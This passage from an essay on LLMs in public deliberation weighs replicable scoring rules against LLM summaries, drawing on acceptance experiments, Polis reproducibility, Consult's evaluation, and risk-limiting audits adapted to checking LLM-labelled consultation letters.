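A concrete case can also produce milder reactions than a general question about AI. In *With AI through the energy crisis*, Lünich, Roth and Starke (2026) had 1,205 people in Germany read about choosing sites for wind turbines. Either an AI system or a citizens' council proposed the sites, which then needed officials' approval. The researchers detected no difference between the two versions in how fair people found the process or how far they accepted the decision. People felt they had less influence in the AI version, by 0.23 points on a five-point scale. That may have had little to do with AI, since a citizens' council visibly invites residents to take part, while the AI system only analysed data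 about them.

The experiment most relevant to the shopkeeper is one in which people really lost a vote. *Pluralistic Discussions, Graceful Losers?*, by Billen and Bernhard-Rump, describes a simulated citizens' assembly in which 1,552 people in Germany discussed either euthanasia or online alcohol sales for ten days and then voted. Losers accepted the decision less than winners did, but the gap was smaller among people who felt that the discussion had included diverse views. An AI feature that suggested replies to opposing views tended to strengthen this feeling, though the effects were modest. Because the researchers randomly assigned the features but not the feeling, people who accepted the result may simply have remembered the discussion more kindly. Similarly, participants in a study by Fulay and colleagues rated unwelcome decisions as more legitimate after exploring other people's views.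 In both studies, losers seem to have responded to what they learned about the other side, without being given a calculation to check.

There is less evidence about courts. Zhang and Xu (2025), in *The Consistency-Acceptability Divergence of LLMs in Judicial Decision-Making*, argue that making an LLM's rulings more consistent will not make the public accept them, because people also expect a judge to respond to the particular case. They cite an experiment with 1,800 participants, who preferred judges to rely on their own expertise alone. This is evidence that people dislike judges using AI, but it is little evidence about the effect of consistency, because the experiment did not vary consistency between groups.

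### The missing experiment

None of these studies varies whether anyone can replicate the decision. Access to an algorithm, a yearly audit and an appeal are similar to replicability but don't guarantee it. People can have access to an algorithm without being able to run it, an audit for bias may never cover their own case, and a review board can overturn a correct calculation for other reasons.

A direct test would give people the same decision with or without the chance to have an independent body rerun it. Participants could write a short application for a £20 bonus, and an LLM could decide who gets it. Rejected applicants would all receive similar letters with similar reasons. One group's letter would add that an independent audit office will rerun the decision on request and report whether the result matches. Another group's letter would offer a review by a person instead. The researchers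 would then ask participants how legitimate they found the decision, and count how many requested the rerun or complained.

The comparison group should also get an extra sentence, such as a statement that the program follows the applicable regulations. Otherwise a rise in acceptance might come from the reassuring tone, as it apparently did in Henning and Langenbach's experiment. The researchers would have to ensure that participants understood the offer. An exact rerun of a refusal gives another refusal, so people who mistake the rerun for a second chance would misunderstand what they were accepting.

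Such a study would need nearly 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation, which is about half the gap between politicians and AI in Starke and Lünich's ratings of the process. Lazar and Manuali's claim is about losers in particular. Testing whether the offer helps losers more than winners, again by a fifth of a standard deviation, would take about 780 people in each of four groups, or more than 3,100 in all.

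If the rerun made losers more willing to accept the decision, Lazar and Manuali's practical claim would gain support. If only the review by a person did so, losers may care more about getting another hearing than about checking the first one. Researchers could tell another group that the LLM had rejected the same application in 70 of 100 runs. If people react to this as they do to decisions based on the day of the week, acceptance would fall, and an agency with an unstable model would have a reason not to disclose the instability.

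### Why acceptance does not settle legitimacy

Even a clear result would not affect Grossi's argument, which is about what officials can justify. People often accept things that nobody has justified to them, and the reference to "applicable regulations" is one example. LLMs make this problem worse because they can easily write a specific and plausible reason for any result. Reasons of this kind raised perceived fairness the most in Henning and Langenbach's experiment, but an LLM's stated reason may have had no influence on its decision.

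People can also accept a summary without noticing what is missing from it. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations* (2025), which collected material from 7,500 participants in the United States, found that LLM summaries tend to under-represent minority positions. Most residents could read such a summary of the street consultation, recognise their own opinion and be satisfied. If the city then measured perceived legitimacy, the score would be high partly because few people had a complaint.

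People can also mistakenly reject a sound procedure. Starke and Lünich point out that people may reject an AI system even if it is fair and transparent and produces good results. In Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's experiment, respondents gave AI lower ratings before it had done anything. A council that dropped every procedure people disliked would sometimes replace a sound procedure with a worse one.

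A council still has to take such reactions seriously, because they can affect who takes part. Suppose that 20,000 residents would answer a consultation run by people, and 6,000 of them are wary of AI. If a third of those 6,000 stay away when the council announces that an LLM will read the replies, wary residents fall from 30% to 22% of respondents. If they are also more likely than others to oppose closing the street, the summary will understate the opposition even if the LLM reads every reply correctly.

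## Could a simpler algorithm do the same work?

If a council doesn't use an LLM, it avoids putting off residents who distrust AI. Where legitimacy matters, Grossi would lean towards a simpler algorithm whose results people can replicate, even if those results are only approximate. Replication is a weaker reason for this than he supposed, since an audit office can often repeat an LLM's computation too. A small example suggests a better reason.

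### Ten people and four ideas

The algorithms Grossi prefers need only the table of participants' reactions, not the text of the ideas. Suppose ten people react to four ideas for the shopping street, and the platform can display two. Idea A is to close the street to cars, B is to plant trees, C is to let delivery vans in until 11 a.m., and D is to change nothing.

| Participants | A | B | C | D |
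|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven people | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Two people | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| One person | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the platform displays the two ideas with the most approvals, A and B, three people see nothing they agree with. Researchers have proposed scoring whole sets of ideas instead. Coverage scoring gives a set 1 point for each person who approves of at least one idea in it. Harmonic scoring gives 1 point for the first idea in the set that a person approves of, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on. With four ideas, there are only six possible pairs to score.

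| Displayed ideas | Coverage score | Harmonic score |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 7 | 7 × (1 + 1/2) = 10.5 |
| A and C | 7 + 2 = 9 | 7 + 2 = 9 |
| B and C | 7 + 2 = 9 | 7 + 2 = 9 |
| A and D | 7 + 1 = 8 | 7 + 1 = 8 |
| B and D | 7 + 1 = 8 | 7 + 1 = 8 |
| C and D | 2 + 1 = 3 | 2 + 1 = 3 |

Harmonic scoring selects A and B. Coverage scoring produces a tie between two pairs, A and C or B and C, so the platform must say beforehand how it breaks ties, for example by preferring the older idea or by a public random draw. Otherwise whoever runs the platform can decide whether participants see the proposal to close the street or the one to plant trees.

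Anyone can redo these sums on paper, so people who dislike the result have to argue about the rule. A supporter of C can complain that harmonic scoring leaves three people out of ten with nothing. One of the seven can reply that a second idea backed by seven people has a better claim to the space than an idea backed by two. Both can also see how close the result was. Once A is in the set, B adds 3.5 points under harmonic scoring and C adds 2, so C would have won with four supporters. The losing side can dispute something specific, as it can after a vote, and this is a better argument for Grossi's rule than the number of parameters in an LLM.

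The mathematics does not determine which rule is fair. *Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* (Aziz, Brill and colleagues, 2014) proposed a minimum standard. If a platform displays k ideas to n people, then in any group of at least n/k people who all approve of the same idea, someone must approve of an idea on display. In the example n/k is five, so the standard applies only to the group of seven, and both A with B and A with C meet it. The council would have to choose between the pairs and defend its choice.

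The choice of rule matters more when opinion splits into two large camps. *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (Halpern, Kehne and colleagues, 2022) describes a discussion in which 51% of participants agree with one set of comments and 49% with another. A list of the most popular comments would contain none from the 49%. If the list has ten places, harmonic scoring gives five to each camp. Coverage scoring scores a five-five split and a nine-one split equally, because in both cases everyone approves of at least one comment on the list.

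### Hard to find, easy to check

With 1,000 ideas and eight places, there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁹ possible sets. A computer that scored a billion sets every second would need more than 750 years to score them all. Cleverer methods help, but finding the set with the best coverage is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

Scoring a proposed set is easy. For 20,000 residents and eight ideas, a laptop can read the 160,000 entries in well under a second. *Approval-Based Committee Voting under Incomplete Information* (2021) notes that a computer can also quickly test whether a set meets the standard of Aziz and colleagues. If the shopkeeper finds a set that scores higher than the city's, everyone can confirm it. Confirming that no better set exists is much harder, so the city should publish its score and method without promising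 that its set is the best.

*Diverse Committees with Incomplete or Inaccurate Approval Ballots* (Lindeboom, Grossi and colleagues, 2025) studies a simple method for coverage scoring. The method starts with the most popular idea, then repeatedly adds the idea approved by the most people who don't yet approve of any chosen idea. It always covers at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, as many people as the best set of the same size, and no fast method can guarantee more unless every NP-complete problem has a fast solution. It can miss the best set even in tiny cases. Suppose we must choose two ideas for six people, where persons 2 to 5 approve of one idea, persons 1 to 3 of another and persons 4 to 6 of a third. The method takes the idea with four supporters first and ends up covering five people, although the other two ideas would have covered all six.

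This is the approximation Grossi has in mind, and it seems to lose little in practice. On 18 real discussions from Polis, the better of two such methods covered 6.3% more people on average than choosing the most popular ideas. The method is also easy to repeat exactly, because coverage is a count of people and rounding cannot change it. Some alternatives begin with a random set of ideas and swap ideas in and out until the score stops rising. Different starting sets can lead to different final sets, so the platform would have to publish the one it started with.

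### The votes nobody cast

The example assumed that all ten people had reacted to all four ideas. In a Polis discussion about ride-sharing in Taiwan, participants submitted 197 comments, and the average participant voted on about 5% of them, according to Halpern and colleagues.

Gaps in the votes make it hard to estimate coverage and harmonic scores, which depend on how far the supporters of different ideas overlap. In the Polis conversations analysed in *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff 2026), the median participant cast 28 votes in a first session of about four minutes. If 20,000 residents each voted on 28 ideas chosen at random from 1,000, every idea would get about 560 votes, enough to estimate its popularity to within about four percentage points. But only about 15 people would have voted on any particular pair of ideas, too few to tell how far their supporters overlap. Halpern and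 colleagues, like Lindeboom and colleagues, therefore have the platform use earlier answers to choose what to ask newcomers. This needs far fewer votes, but the order in which people arrive can then affect the result.

Polis, more crudely, fills each gap with the average vote on that idea. If 80% of those who voted on an idea approved of it, Polis records an approval of 0.8 for everyone who never saw it. It would have filled in 187 other opinions for a participant in Taiwan who voted on ten comments. Grossi thinks that filling in opinions may be undemocratic, because it attributes views to people who never expressed them. Remesh, a commercial platform, predicts the missing votes with a model that uses a language model's representation of the text, so a table of approvals can contain the output of a neural network.

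To draw its map, Polis then reduces hundreds of dimensions, one for each idea, to two. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the flat surface with the smallest sum of squared distances to the participants' positions. Two people can appear side by side on the map even though they disagree about ideas that had little influence on where the surface lies. Grossi points out that the method was not designed for yes-or-no votes. Finally, Polis sorts people into groups by placing a few centres on the map and assigning each person to the nearest one. Someone with unusual views may end up in a group whose centre is far from their own views.

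All these steps run on an ordinary computer, yet Gelauff could not reproduce the groups Polis had reported. He recalculated the number of groups from the final votes in 112 conversations and got the reported number in only 70. He found more groups in 33 and fewer in 9.

Polis recalculates the groups as votes come in, starting each time from its previous result. The final groups therefore depend on the whole history of the conversation, but the files that Polis publishes contain only the last state, so other people can't reliably reproduce the groups from them. The random state from which Polis starts its calculation was not the cause. When Gelauff tried six random starts in each of 180 conversations, the groups were identical in 97.8% of cases. An open-weight LLM has the same problem if its operator keeps poor records. Polis's operators could solve it by saving the earlier states, or by calculating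 the groups afresh from the final votes with a published rule. Gelauff advises organisers to do their own analysis once voting has closed.

Other choices in the software affect what the public appears to think. Polis sorts participants into two to five groups, so it is not set up to find that everyone belongs to one. It also uses a formula to decide which statements to show more often, and part of that formula is the square of (agreements + 1)/(votes + 2). If ten people have voted on each of two statements, all agreeing with one and all disagreeing with the other, this part is 11² = 121 times as large for the popular statement. From March 2025 to July 2026, a bug switched the formula off, and every statement had an equal chance of being shown. Gelauff could discover this because the code is public, but a participant would not have noticed.

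Participants can be at least as satisfied with a more transparent algorithm. In *The Efficacy of Different Analysis Algorithms for Summarizing Online Deliberations*, Venkat (2024) ran a randomised trial with a nationally representative sample and found that people felt better represented by a summary from an algorithm based on voting theory than by one from Polis's clustering.

### What a table of approvals leaves out

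All these methods treat an approval as a 1, whatever the reason for it. One resident may want the street closed because her child has asthma, and a café owner because he wants to put tables outside. The methods also can't write a compromise that nobody has proposed, such as closing the street except for morning deliveries. And they can't translate a statement for residents who don't speak its language.

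The city in the example has a more basic problem, because it has 20,000 letters and no table to score. To use a scoring rule, it would have had to run a different consultation, in which residents reacted to statements within Polis's 140-character limit. Grossi's rule helps only where a simpler algorithm can do the job, and he acknowledges that no robust method yet exists for extracting arguments from text. For letters that residents have already sent, the realistic alternative to an LLM is to have officers read them.

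Adding more structure can preserve some of the reasoning. *Combining Voting and Abstract Argumentation to Understand Online Discussions* (2024) combines approvals with a record of which arguments conflict, and selects a few coherent viewpoints to represent the participants. But somebody has to read the arguments to decide which ones conflict.

### When both kinds of tool did the same job

The most direct comparison is in *Question the Questions* (De, Gelauff and colleagues, 2025). At large deliberative events, participants propose questions for a panel of experts, who have time to answer only a few. The researchers compared the questions that human moderators had chosen for 12 such panels with two alternatives. An optimising program selected from the participants' questions, and GPT-4o wrote new ones that were meant to represent them all.

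They scored each list by finding the largest group of people whom a single missing question would have served better than anything on the list, then dividing the size of that group by the number of participants per question. On the first panel, 57 people shared eight questions, or about seven people per question. The largest such group had six people under the moderator's list and three under the program's, which gives scores of 0.84 and 0.42. Lower scores are better, and a score above 1 means that a group large enough to deserve its own question did not get one. The table shows averages over the 12 panels.

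| How the list came about | Average score |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 1.25 |
| Human moderator | 1.10 |
| GPT-4o, average of 100 lists | 0.82 |
| Program choosing participants' own questions | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o, best of 100 lists | 0.44 |

The program beat GPT-4o's average list on every panel. Against the best of the 100 lists, it won on six panels, tied on three and lost on three. This comparison favours the program because it searched for the lowest possible score, while GPT-4o wrote its lists without that target. Newer models might also do better. Still, for choosing among things that people have already written, the replicable method did no worse on this measure than GPT-4o typically did.

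But the scores depend on a neural network. Participants had not voted on one another's questions, so De and colleagues assumed that people would like questions similar to their own. They measured similarity with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model computes from a text. On one panel, the best list according to one embedding model scored 0.29 with that model and 0.86 with another. A platform that collected real approvals would not need to estimate them from similarity.

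LLMs do better when the task is to write something new. *Supernotes* (2024) used an LLM to combine the notes that users of a social network write to correct misleading posts. In blind comparisons with the best existing note, participants chose the LLM's note 75.2% of the time. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022) similarly found that people preferred consensus statements from a language model to opinions written by individual members of their group. A method that can only select from existing texts could not have produced the texts people preferred.

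### Is the loss worth accepting?

Syed, Zanker and Silaghi (2026) argue in *Rules Before Oracles* that in a binding process, software that decides which arguments voters read before they vote must follow a published rule that any participant can recompute, however good the alternative. They would compare quality only among programs that meet this condition. They grant that an LLM has found more common ground than human mediators, but they think this does not remove the requirement, just as nobody would accept an accurate vote count that could not be audited.

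Syed and colleagues also try to show that meeting the condition sacrifices little. In about 17,000 simulated runs, the selections their rule showed voters covered about 3.5 percentage points fewer of the available reasons than near-ideal selections would have. But when every simulated participant gave proper reasons, a random selection did about as well as the rule, so this measure could hardly have revealed a large loss. It also doesn't count the value of a compromise that nobody had written. The simulation assumed that each argument already had labels listing its reasons. Syed and colleagues would let a language model produce these labels when people submit their arguments, so that the writers can see and correct them.

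Protecting minority views is another reason for the council to prefer a scoring rule. Even *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026), which argues for using LLMs, concedes that their summaries often under-represent these views. With harmonic scoring, the council can promise in advance that the list will include an idea from any group above a certain size, provided the group's members agree on one and the votes are complete. But the council has to choose the rule carefully, because *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (Hafid, Berriche and Cointet, 2026) compared several and found that none was best by every democratic standard. On divisive questions, choosing the most popular opinions represented participants no better than choosing at random.

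The case against accepting the loss is that a process can also lose legitimacy by leaving people out. A resident who cannot read the statements in the local language gains nothing from being able to recompute the result. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* adds that human moderators would cost far too much in a discussion among tens of thousands of people at once. And if a compromise would have satisfied both the shopkeeper and her opponents, a rule that prevents anyone from finding it leaves both sides worse off, though neither will ever know.

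The council therefore has little reason to use an LLM to choose which of the residents' ideas to display. No scoring rule can replace an LLM for drafting a compromise, but the two can work together. An LLM could propose an idea E, closing the street except for morning deliveries, and residents could approve or reject it like any other.

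## How can the results be checked when an LLM is used?

When residents vote on a compromise an LLM drafted, they can read it and decide whether they like it, so nobody needs to repeat the computation that produced it. Other uses of LLMs might allow similar checks. If people can check a result well enough, it matters less whether they can replicate the process behind it. Election experts have worked for twenty years on how to check results this way, because elections also depend on software that voters cannot inspect.

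### Elections that survive bad software

Rivest and Wack (2006), in *On the notion of “software independence” in voting systems*, call a voting system software-independent if an undetected fault in its software cannot cause an undetectable change in the outcome. The Nedap machines that Germany's constitutional court rejected would fail this test, but a machine that also prints each vote on paper for the voter to check can pass. If the law lets officials treat the paper records as the official ballots, they can also correct the result without holding a new election. Rivest and Wack call this strong software independence.

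They don't think testing the software is enough. They mention a voting system that was supposed to hold 10,000 votes but held only 3,000. It lost 4,400 votes, officials had to rerun part of the election, and a test on election day would probably not have revealed the problem. Officials can confirm that a machine is running the approved program, but that program may contain errors. Similarly, reruns and cryptographic proofs of an LLM's output cannot show that the model read the letters correctly.

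Jamroga, Ryan and colleagues (2023) report in *A Declaration of Software Independence* that the voluntary US guidelines for voting systems adopted the principle of software independence in February 2021. They warn that people can miss a detectable error if nobody carries out the check, and that a check is useful only if it is legal and affordable. An audit also has to avoid false alarms, but a system that rejected every result, including the correct ones, would satisfy the original definition if it were read literally.

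### Checking 96 ballots out of 10,000

The usual check is a risk-limiting audit, in which people compare a random sample of paper ballots with the machine's readings. Lindeman and Stark (2012) give the example of an election with 10,000 ballots in which the machine reports 4,000 votes for the winner and 3,500 for the runner-up. If the two actually tied, the machine must have given the winner at least 250 of the runner-up's votes, or made a larger number of smaller errors. If 250 ballots, or 2.5%, were wrong, the chance that 96 random draws would include none of them is 0.975⁹⁶, or about 9%. Auditors who find no errors in 96 ballots can therefore stop with less than a 10% risk of letting a wrong result stand. If they find errors, they draw more ballots, and may eventually count all of them by hand.

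The size of the sample depends mostly on how close the result is, and hardly at all on the number of ballots. Barack Obama received 61.1% of the 13.7 million votes in California in 2008. Lindeman and Stark calculate that examining about 97 ballots could have confirmed his win in a slightly different kind of audit.

The audit of a 2011 local election in Merced County, California, is the closest example to checking an LLM's outputs. The county's machines could not report how they had read each ballot, so a doctoral student wrote a program to read images of all 7,120 ballots. The auditors put its readings online so that nobody could change them unnoticed. Four people then supplied two digits each for a random seed, which was used to select 198 ballots. The auditors read these by hand, and their readings all matched the program's. This check did not require anyone to understand the program, trust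 the student or run the program again.

Movement Advancement Project (2026) counts 16 US states that conduct risk-limiting audits. The United States has no national standard for election audits, according to the Election Assistance Commission's *Election Audits Across the United States* (2025). Texas scheduled audits of its November 2026 election for 19 and 20 November and opened them to poll watchers (Texas Secretary of State, *Planning for Risk-Limiting Audits*, 2026).

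### Auditing 10,000 letters

Suppose a smaller city also asks its residents whether to close the main street to cars. It gets 10,000 letters, and an LLM labels each one "support", "oppose" or "unclear". The letters can serve as the paper ballots. The city numbers them and publishes the LLM's label for each number. It draws 300 numbers at random in public only after publishing the labels, because an official who knew the numbers beforehand could correct those 300 labels and leave the rest wrong. People who have not seen the LLM's labels then read the 300 letters and label them by published rules.

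If 1% of the LLM's labels were wrong, the chance that all 300 in the sample were right would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So if the readers find no errors, the city can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%, or no more than about 100 wrong labels among the 10,000. At two minutes a letter, the reading would take only ten hours. The audit checks the labels that the city published, so it works even if the LLM would label the letters differently tomorrow.

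An error rate below 1% is low enough to confirm some results but not others. Suppose the LLM counted 5,000 supporters, 4,600 opponents and 400 unclear letters. A 1% error rate would mean 100 errors in these 10,000 letters, too few to reverse the result, because even a tie would require the LLM to have mistaken at least 200 opponents for supporters. If supporters led by only 100, then 50 such mistakes could mean a tie, and the readers would need to check about 600 letters and find no errors. If they found six errors among the first 300, the true rate could be nearly 4%. That would be up to 400 wrong labels, enough to reverse even the lead of 400, so the city would have to read more letters.

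Residents who know their letter's number could also look up its label and complain if it is wrong. The city shouldn't rely on this alone. Jamroga and colleagues cite considerable evidence that voters rarely check the paper a voting machine prints, and probably would not notice a changed vote.

Letters are also harder to audit than ballots. Lindeman and Stark assume that each ballot has one correct reading, and they want officials to set the rules for reading ballots before the audit starts. Most marks on ballots are clear, but a letter can be hesitant, and readers cannot say whether the LLM mislabelled it until the city has decided how to treat hesitation.

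### Twenty letters about a clinic

This audit can find no errors even when the city's summary leaves out something important. Suppose 20 of the 10,000 letters come from patients who can reach a dialysis clinic only by car, and the summary reports the numbers correctly but doesn't mention the clinic. The chance that the sample of 300 includes none of those letters is 0.998³⁰⁰, or about 55%. Even if the readers come across one, they will see that "oppose" is the correct label and record no error.

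Lazar and Manuali consider this a general weakness of LLM summaries. The models tend to report common points well, even uninformative ones, and to miss rare points that matter more. They may leave out a brilliant suggestion, or a warning from a few people whom the policy would seriously harm.

The city could ask its readers to note anything in each letter that the summary omits. They would need to read about 1,500 letters for a 95% chance of finding at least one from the clinic's patients. The city could also show a draft summary to organisations that represent patients, disabled people and traders, since they know what concerns to look for.

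An overall error rate can also be low when all the errors affect the same group of people. If 100 of 10,000 letters were in Bengali and the LLM misread only those, the error rate would be 1%. The city should therefore check the letters in each language separately, and read every letter in a language if there are only a hundred.

### What happened when officials checked Consult

The British government's Consult tool has been checked much more thoroughly than with a sample of 300. Consult proposes a list of themes from the replies to each question, then uses an LLM to match every reply to one or more of them. It was first used live on the 2,207 responses to a Scottish consultation on regulating cosmetic procedures such as Botox and lip fillers. In the Scottish Government's *Regulation and licensing of non-surgical cosmetic procedures*, officials report that they edited the list of themes and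 then read every response to check how the tool had sorted it.

Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025), in *Consult Evaluation*, compared the tool's themes with the officials' corrected ones. They work for the government unit that built Consult. They used the F1 score, which for a single reply is

F1 = 2 × (themes both chose) / (themes the tool chose + themes the official chose)

If the tool chose themes A and B and the official chose A, B and C, the score is 4/5, or 0.8. The average score was 0.76, and officials left the tool's themes unchanged for 60% of replies. In an earlier test, two human reviewers scored 0.81 against each other and chose exactly the same themes 62% of the time.

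Consult's choices therefore seem to match people's choices almost as well as people's choices match one another. But the Scottish officials saw the tool's choices before making their own, and spent a median of 23 seconds on each reply. They may have accepted doubtful choices that they would not have made themselves, so a stricter test would hide the tool's choices from them.

The officials' corrections also show the problem of missing themes. Consult used the label "Other", meaning a reason not on its list, 47 times, while the officials used it 793 times. In about a third of the cases where the officials added "Other", they also removed "No reason given", so the tool had recorded some people as giving no reason when they had given one that was not on its list. Not every "Other" the officials added was for a missing theme, and some were mistakes. But they later said that most of the missing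 themes had been on Consult's first, longer list and were lost when it was shortened, so checking the list itself might have saved them.

Makinson and colleagues say that the corrections had little effect on the ranking of themes, which they consider more important for policy than exact counts. Officials also called the results "nearly identical" to those of humans, according to the BBC's *AI tool put to test sifting public views on botox and fillers*. On one question, however, the two most common themes changed places. Consult had counted 318 replies for one and 277 for the other, and the corrected figures were 250 and 329. A minister who relied on the uncorrected counts could have been wrong about the public's main concern. On two of the six questions, one theme moved five places.

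The UK government has since said that it will use Consult on major consultations without officials checking every response. Officials will still review the themes and can search the sorted responses on a dashboard. Not checking every response makes sense for consultations with 100,000 replies, but officials who search a dashboard mostly find what they thought to look for. Checking a random sample would also show them errors they did not expect.

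### Links from the summary to the letters

Readers can check a written summary more easily if every claim in it links to the replies behind it. Talk to the City, an open-source tool from the non-profit AI Objectives Institute, lets readers click on a claim in a report to see the quotations it came from. If the city's summary includes the claim that "traders fear losing customers", the shopkeeper could open the 340 letters behind that claim and check whether they support it.

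Such links are especially useful for finding small distortions. Lazar and Manuali cite a study in which researchers used LLMs to summarise public comments on AI policy for an American government agency. The models often introduced subtle but significant changes of meaning. Readers can notice these changes only if they check the summary against the original comments.

Links from claims to letters do not reveal omissions, because a missing claim has no link. The city would also need to show which sentence of the summary covers each letter, and list the letters that no sentence covers. The clinic's patients could then find their letters on that list, unless the LLM had wrongly linked the letters to a vague sentence such as "some residents raised concerns about access".

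### Running the model many times

The city can also run the LLM repeatedly and report how much the results vary. Suppose it labels the 10,000 letters 20 times and finds that 600 of them get different labels on different runs. If each of the 600 is equally likely to get "support" or "oppose" on any run, the total number of supporters has a standard deviation of only about 12. The total would look very stable even though the labels of 600 residents depended on chance.

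Officials could read the 600 letters whose labels change between runs themselves instead of relying on a single run. They would still need the random sample, because a model can give a letter the same wrong label every time.

Repeated runs can also recover some of what a single summary leaves out. If a concern has a 5% chance of appearing in any one summary, the chance that it appears in at least one of 50 is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. Officials could list every claim that appears in any of the 50 summaries and check the rare ones against the letters. Some will be invented, but one might be the real concern about the clinic. This doesn't help with a concern that the model always leaves out.

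### Appeals to a person

For decisions about individuals, the most important check is an appeal to an official who can change the result. The official should read the application before seeing the LLM's answer, since it is easier to agree with an answer than to reach one independently. The agency should also publish how often officials reverse the LLM's decisions.

Appeals catch only the errors that people complain about. Suppose an LLM wrongly rejects 50 of 1,000 eligible applicants for a benefit. If ten of the 50 appeal and officials correct all ten mistakes, the other 40 still go without the benefit. Those who don't appeal may be the ones who most need help, such as people who are ill or read poorly. Applicants whom the model wrongly approved have no reason to appeal. An agency therefore also needs to check a random sample of decisions, including approvals and unchallenged rejections.

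### The Habermas Machine

When an LLM writes something new, such as a compromise, there may be no correct answer to compare it with. A compromise is good if people can accept it, so the natural check is to have participants ratify the text, either by voting on it or by explicitly approving it. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine includes this step. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues tested it with more than 5,000 people in Britain and published the results in *Science* in 2024.

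Participants in a small group first write their opinions on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many group statements. Another predicts how each participant would rank them, based on what that person wrote. The system combines the predicted rankings using the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares the statements in pairs, and shows the group the statements that do best. The participants then rank these themselves and write criticisms of the winner. The system uses the criticisms to draft new statements, and the group votes again. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

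Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided after the process. The machine's first statements weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, but its statements after the criticisms gave minorities more than a proportional share. A group that wants strict proportionality could reasonably object to this, while others might welcome the extra protection for minorities.

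The process contains a simulated election and a real one. The simulated election is hard to replicate because neural networks produce the predicted rankings, but anyone can recount the rankings that participants gave. A participant who dislikes the final statement can therefore see how many others preferred it. Lazar and Manuali find this kind of reason to accept defeat missing when an LLM decides.

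### Statements with a guarantee

A single statement may not suit people who disagree deeply. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) instead produces a short list of statements, which may contradict one another, to represent different parts of the public. The LLM performs only two narrow tasks, called queries. In a discriminative query, it predicts how highly a particular person would rate a particular statement. In a generative query, it looks for the statement that a group of a given size would rate most highly.

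With 100 people and five statements, each statement should represent 20 people. The procedure searches for the statement whose 20th-highest rating is as high as possible, assigns it to the 20 people who rate it highest, and sets them aside. It repeats this with the remaining 80, and so on, until everyone has a statement.

Fish and colleagues prove that if the LLM answers every query perfectly, the list satisfies balanced justified representation. This means that no group of 20 or more people would all rate another statement at, say, 5 or higher while all rating their assigned statements below 5. Suppose there were such a group. When the round that first set aside one of its members began, the whole group was still available, so at least 20 available people would have rated the other statement 5 or higher. The LLM must therefore have found a statement that 20 available people rated 5 or higher,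 and everyone set aside in that round rated their statement at least that high. This includes the group's member, which contradicts the assumption that the whole group rated their assigned statements below 5. The same reasoning works for any rating, and it covers every statement that anyone could write, not just those that participants proposed.

When GPT-4o predicted people's ratings on a scale from 0 to 6, it was wrong by 0.93 points on average. When two actual ratings differed, it put them in the right order 86.7% of the time. In the follow-up paper *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) point out that the original guarantee fails when the model's answers are imperfect, and they prove one that weakens gradually instead. The larger the model's errors, the larger a group must be, and the more strongly it must prefer another statement, before the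 guarantee protects it.

This approach makes the LLM easier to check than asking it for a fair summary would. Researchers can measure how well a model predicts ratings, and mathematicians can check the proof. But the guarantee does not show how large the model's errors are in a new debate, so organisers would have to measure them again.

### How satisfied were people?

The satisfaction figures for generative social choice differ between versions of the paper. In the version about how far chatbots should adapt to their users, Fish and colleagues report that 93 of 100 Americans felt "mostly" or "perfectly" represented by the statement assigned to them. In the version about abortion, which uses a survey from August 2024, 84 of 100 felt "excellently" or "exceptionally" represented. The topics and answer scales differed, so the lower figure doesn't mean the method got worse.

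Both figures come from participants who had not supplied the original opinions. The researchers assigned 20 of them to each of the five statements, choosing the assignment that made the average rating as high as possible. Each participant was therefore judging the statement that suited them best, as far as the equal groups allowed. This is a fair test of whether the list represents people, but it does not show that they would accept all five statements or a decision based on them.

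In the abortion study, Fish and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to write five statements directly, without their procedure. Of the same 100 people, 78 felt excellently or exceptionally represented by that list, only six fewer than with the procedure's list. The procedure did better on the property it was designed for. To test this, the researchers looked for the largest group whose members all gave the same statement from the other list the top rating, "exceptionally", and gave their assigned statement a lower one. That group had five members for the procedure's list and nine for GPT-4o's. Neither was close to the 20 needed for a violation, although the researchers could test only the statements they had.

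One proposal for high-stakes decisions is to "trust, but verify". Participants would rate the LLM's statements alongside statements that other participants had written. The organisers would adopt the LLM's list only if no sufficiently large group preferred a participant's statement. If a group did, the organisers could run the process again or choose from the statements people had rated. Anyone could repeat this check from the ratings alone. But collecting the ratings would be hard with thousands of participants, because nobody can rate thousands of statements.

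### What approval leaves open

Lazar and Manuali doubt that we can learn much about real politics from approval in such experiments. Most of the participants they discuss had little at stake in the matters they debated, such as how chatbots should behave, and had been invited to be open-minded. When people's jobs or rights depend on the result, they may quickly sort the statements by political side and refuse to compromise. Abortion is a serious subject, but the survey about it was not going to change any law.

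This objection weakens the experimental evidence more than it weakens ratification as a safeguard. If a city puts an LLM's compromise to a binding vote, the stakes are real, and people who refuse to compromise can reject it. If they do, the city loses some time but does not impose the LLM's text on anyone.

Lazar and Manuali also suspect that people may approve a statement because it is vague enough to hide their disagreement. Supporters and opponents of the closure could both accept that "the street should be welcoming to everyone". A council could test for this by asking people who approve a text what it would mean in particular cases, such as whether a delivery van may enter at 10 a.m. or a disabled driver at noon, and checking whether their answers conflict.

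The hardest of their objections to answer with ratification is that participants might have preferred something they never saw. The economists Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal showed in 1978 that whoever controls the proposal can exploit this. Suppose the street is open to cars every day, most residents would like two car-free days a week, and the official who writes the prompt wants three. In a vote between three days and none, three wins because it is closer to what most residents want, but two would have beaten three if anyone had proposed it.

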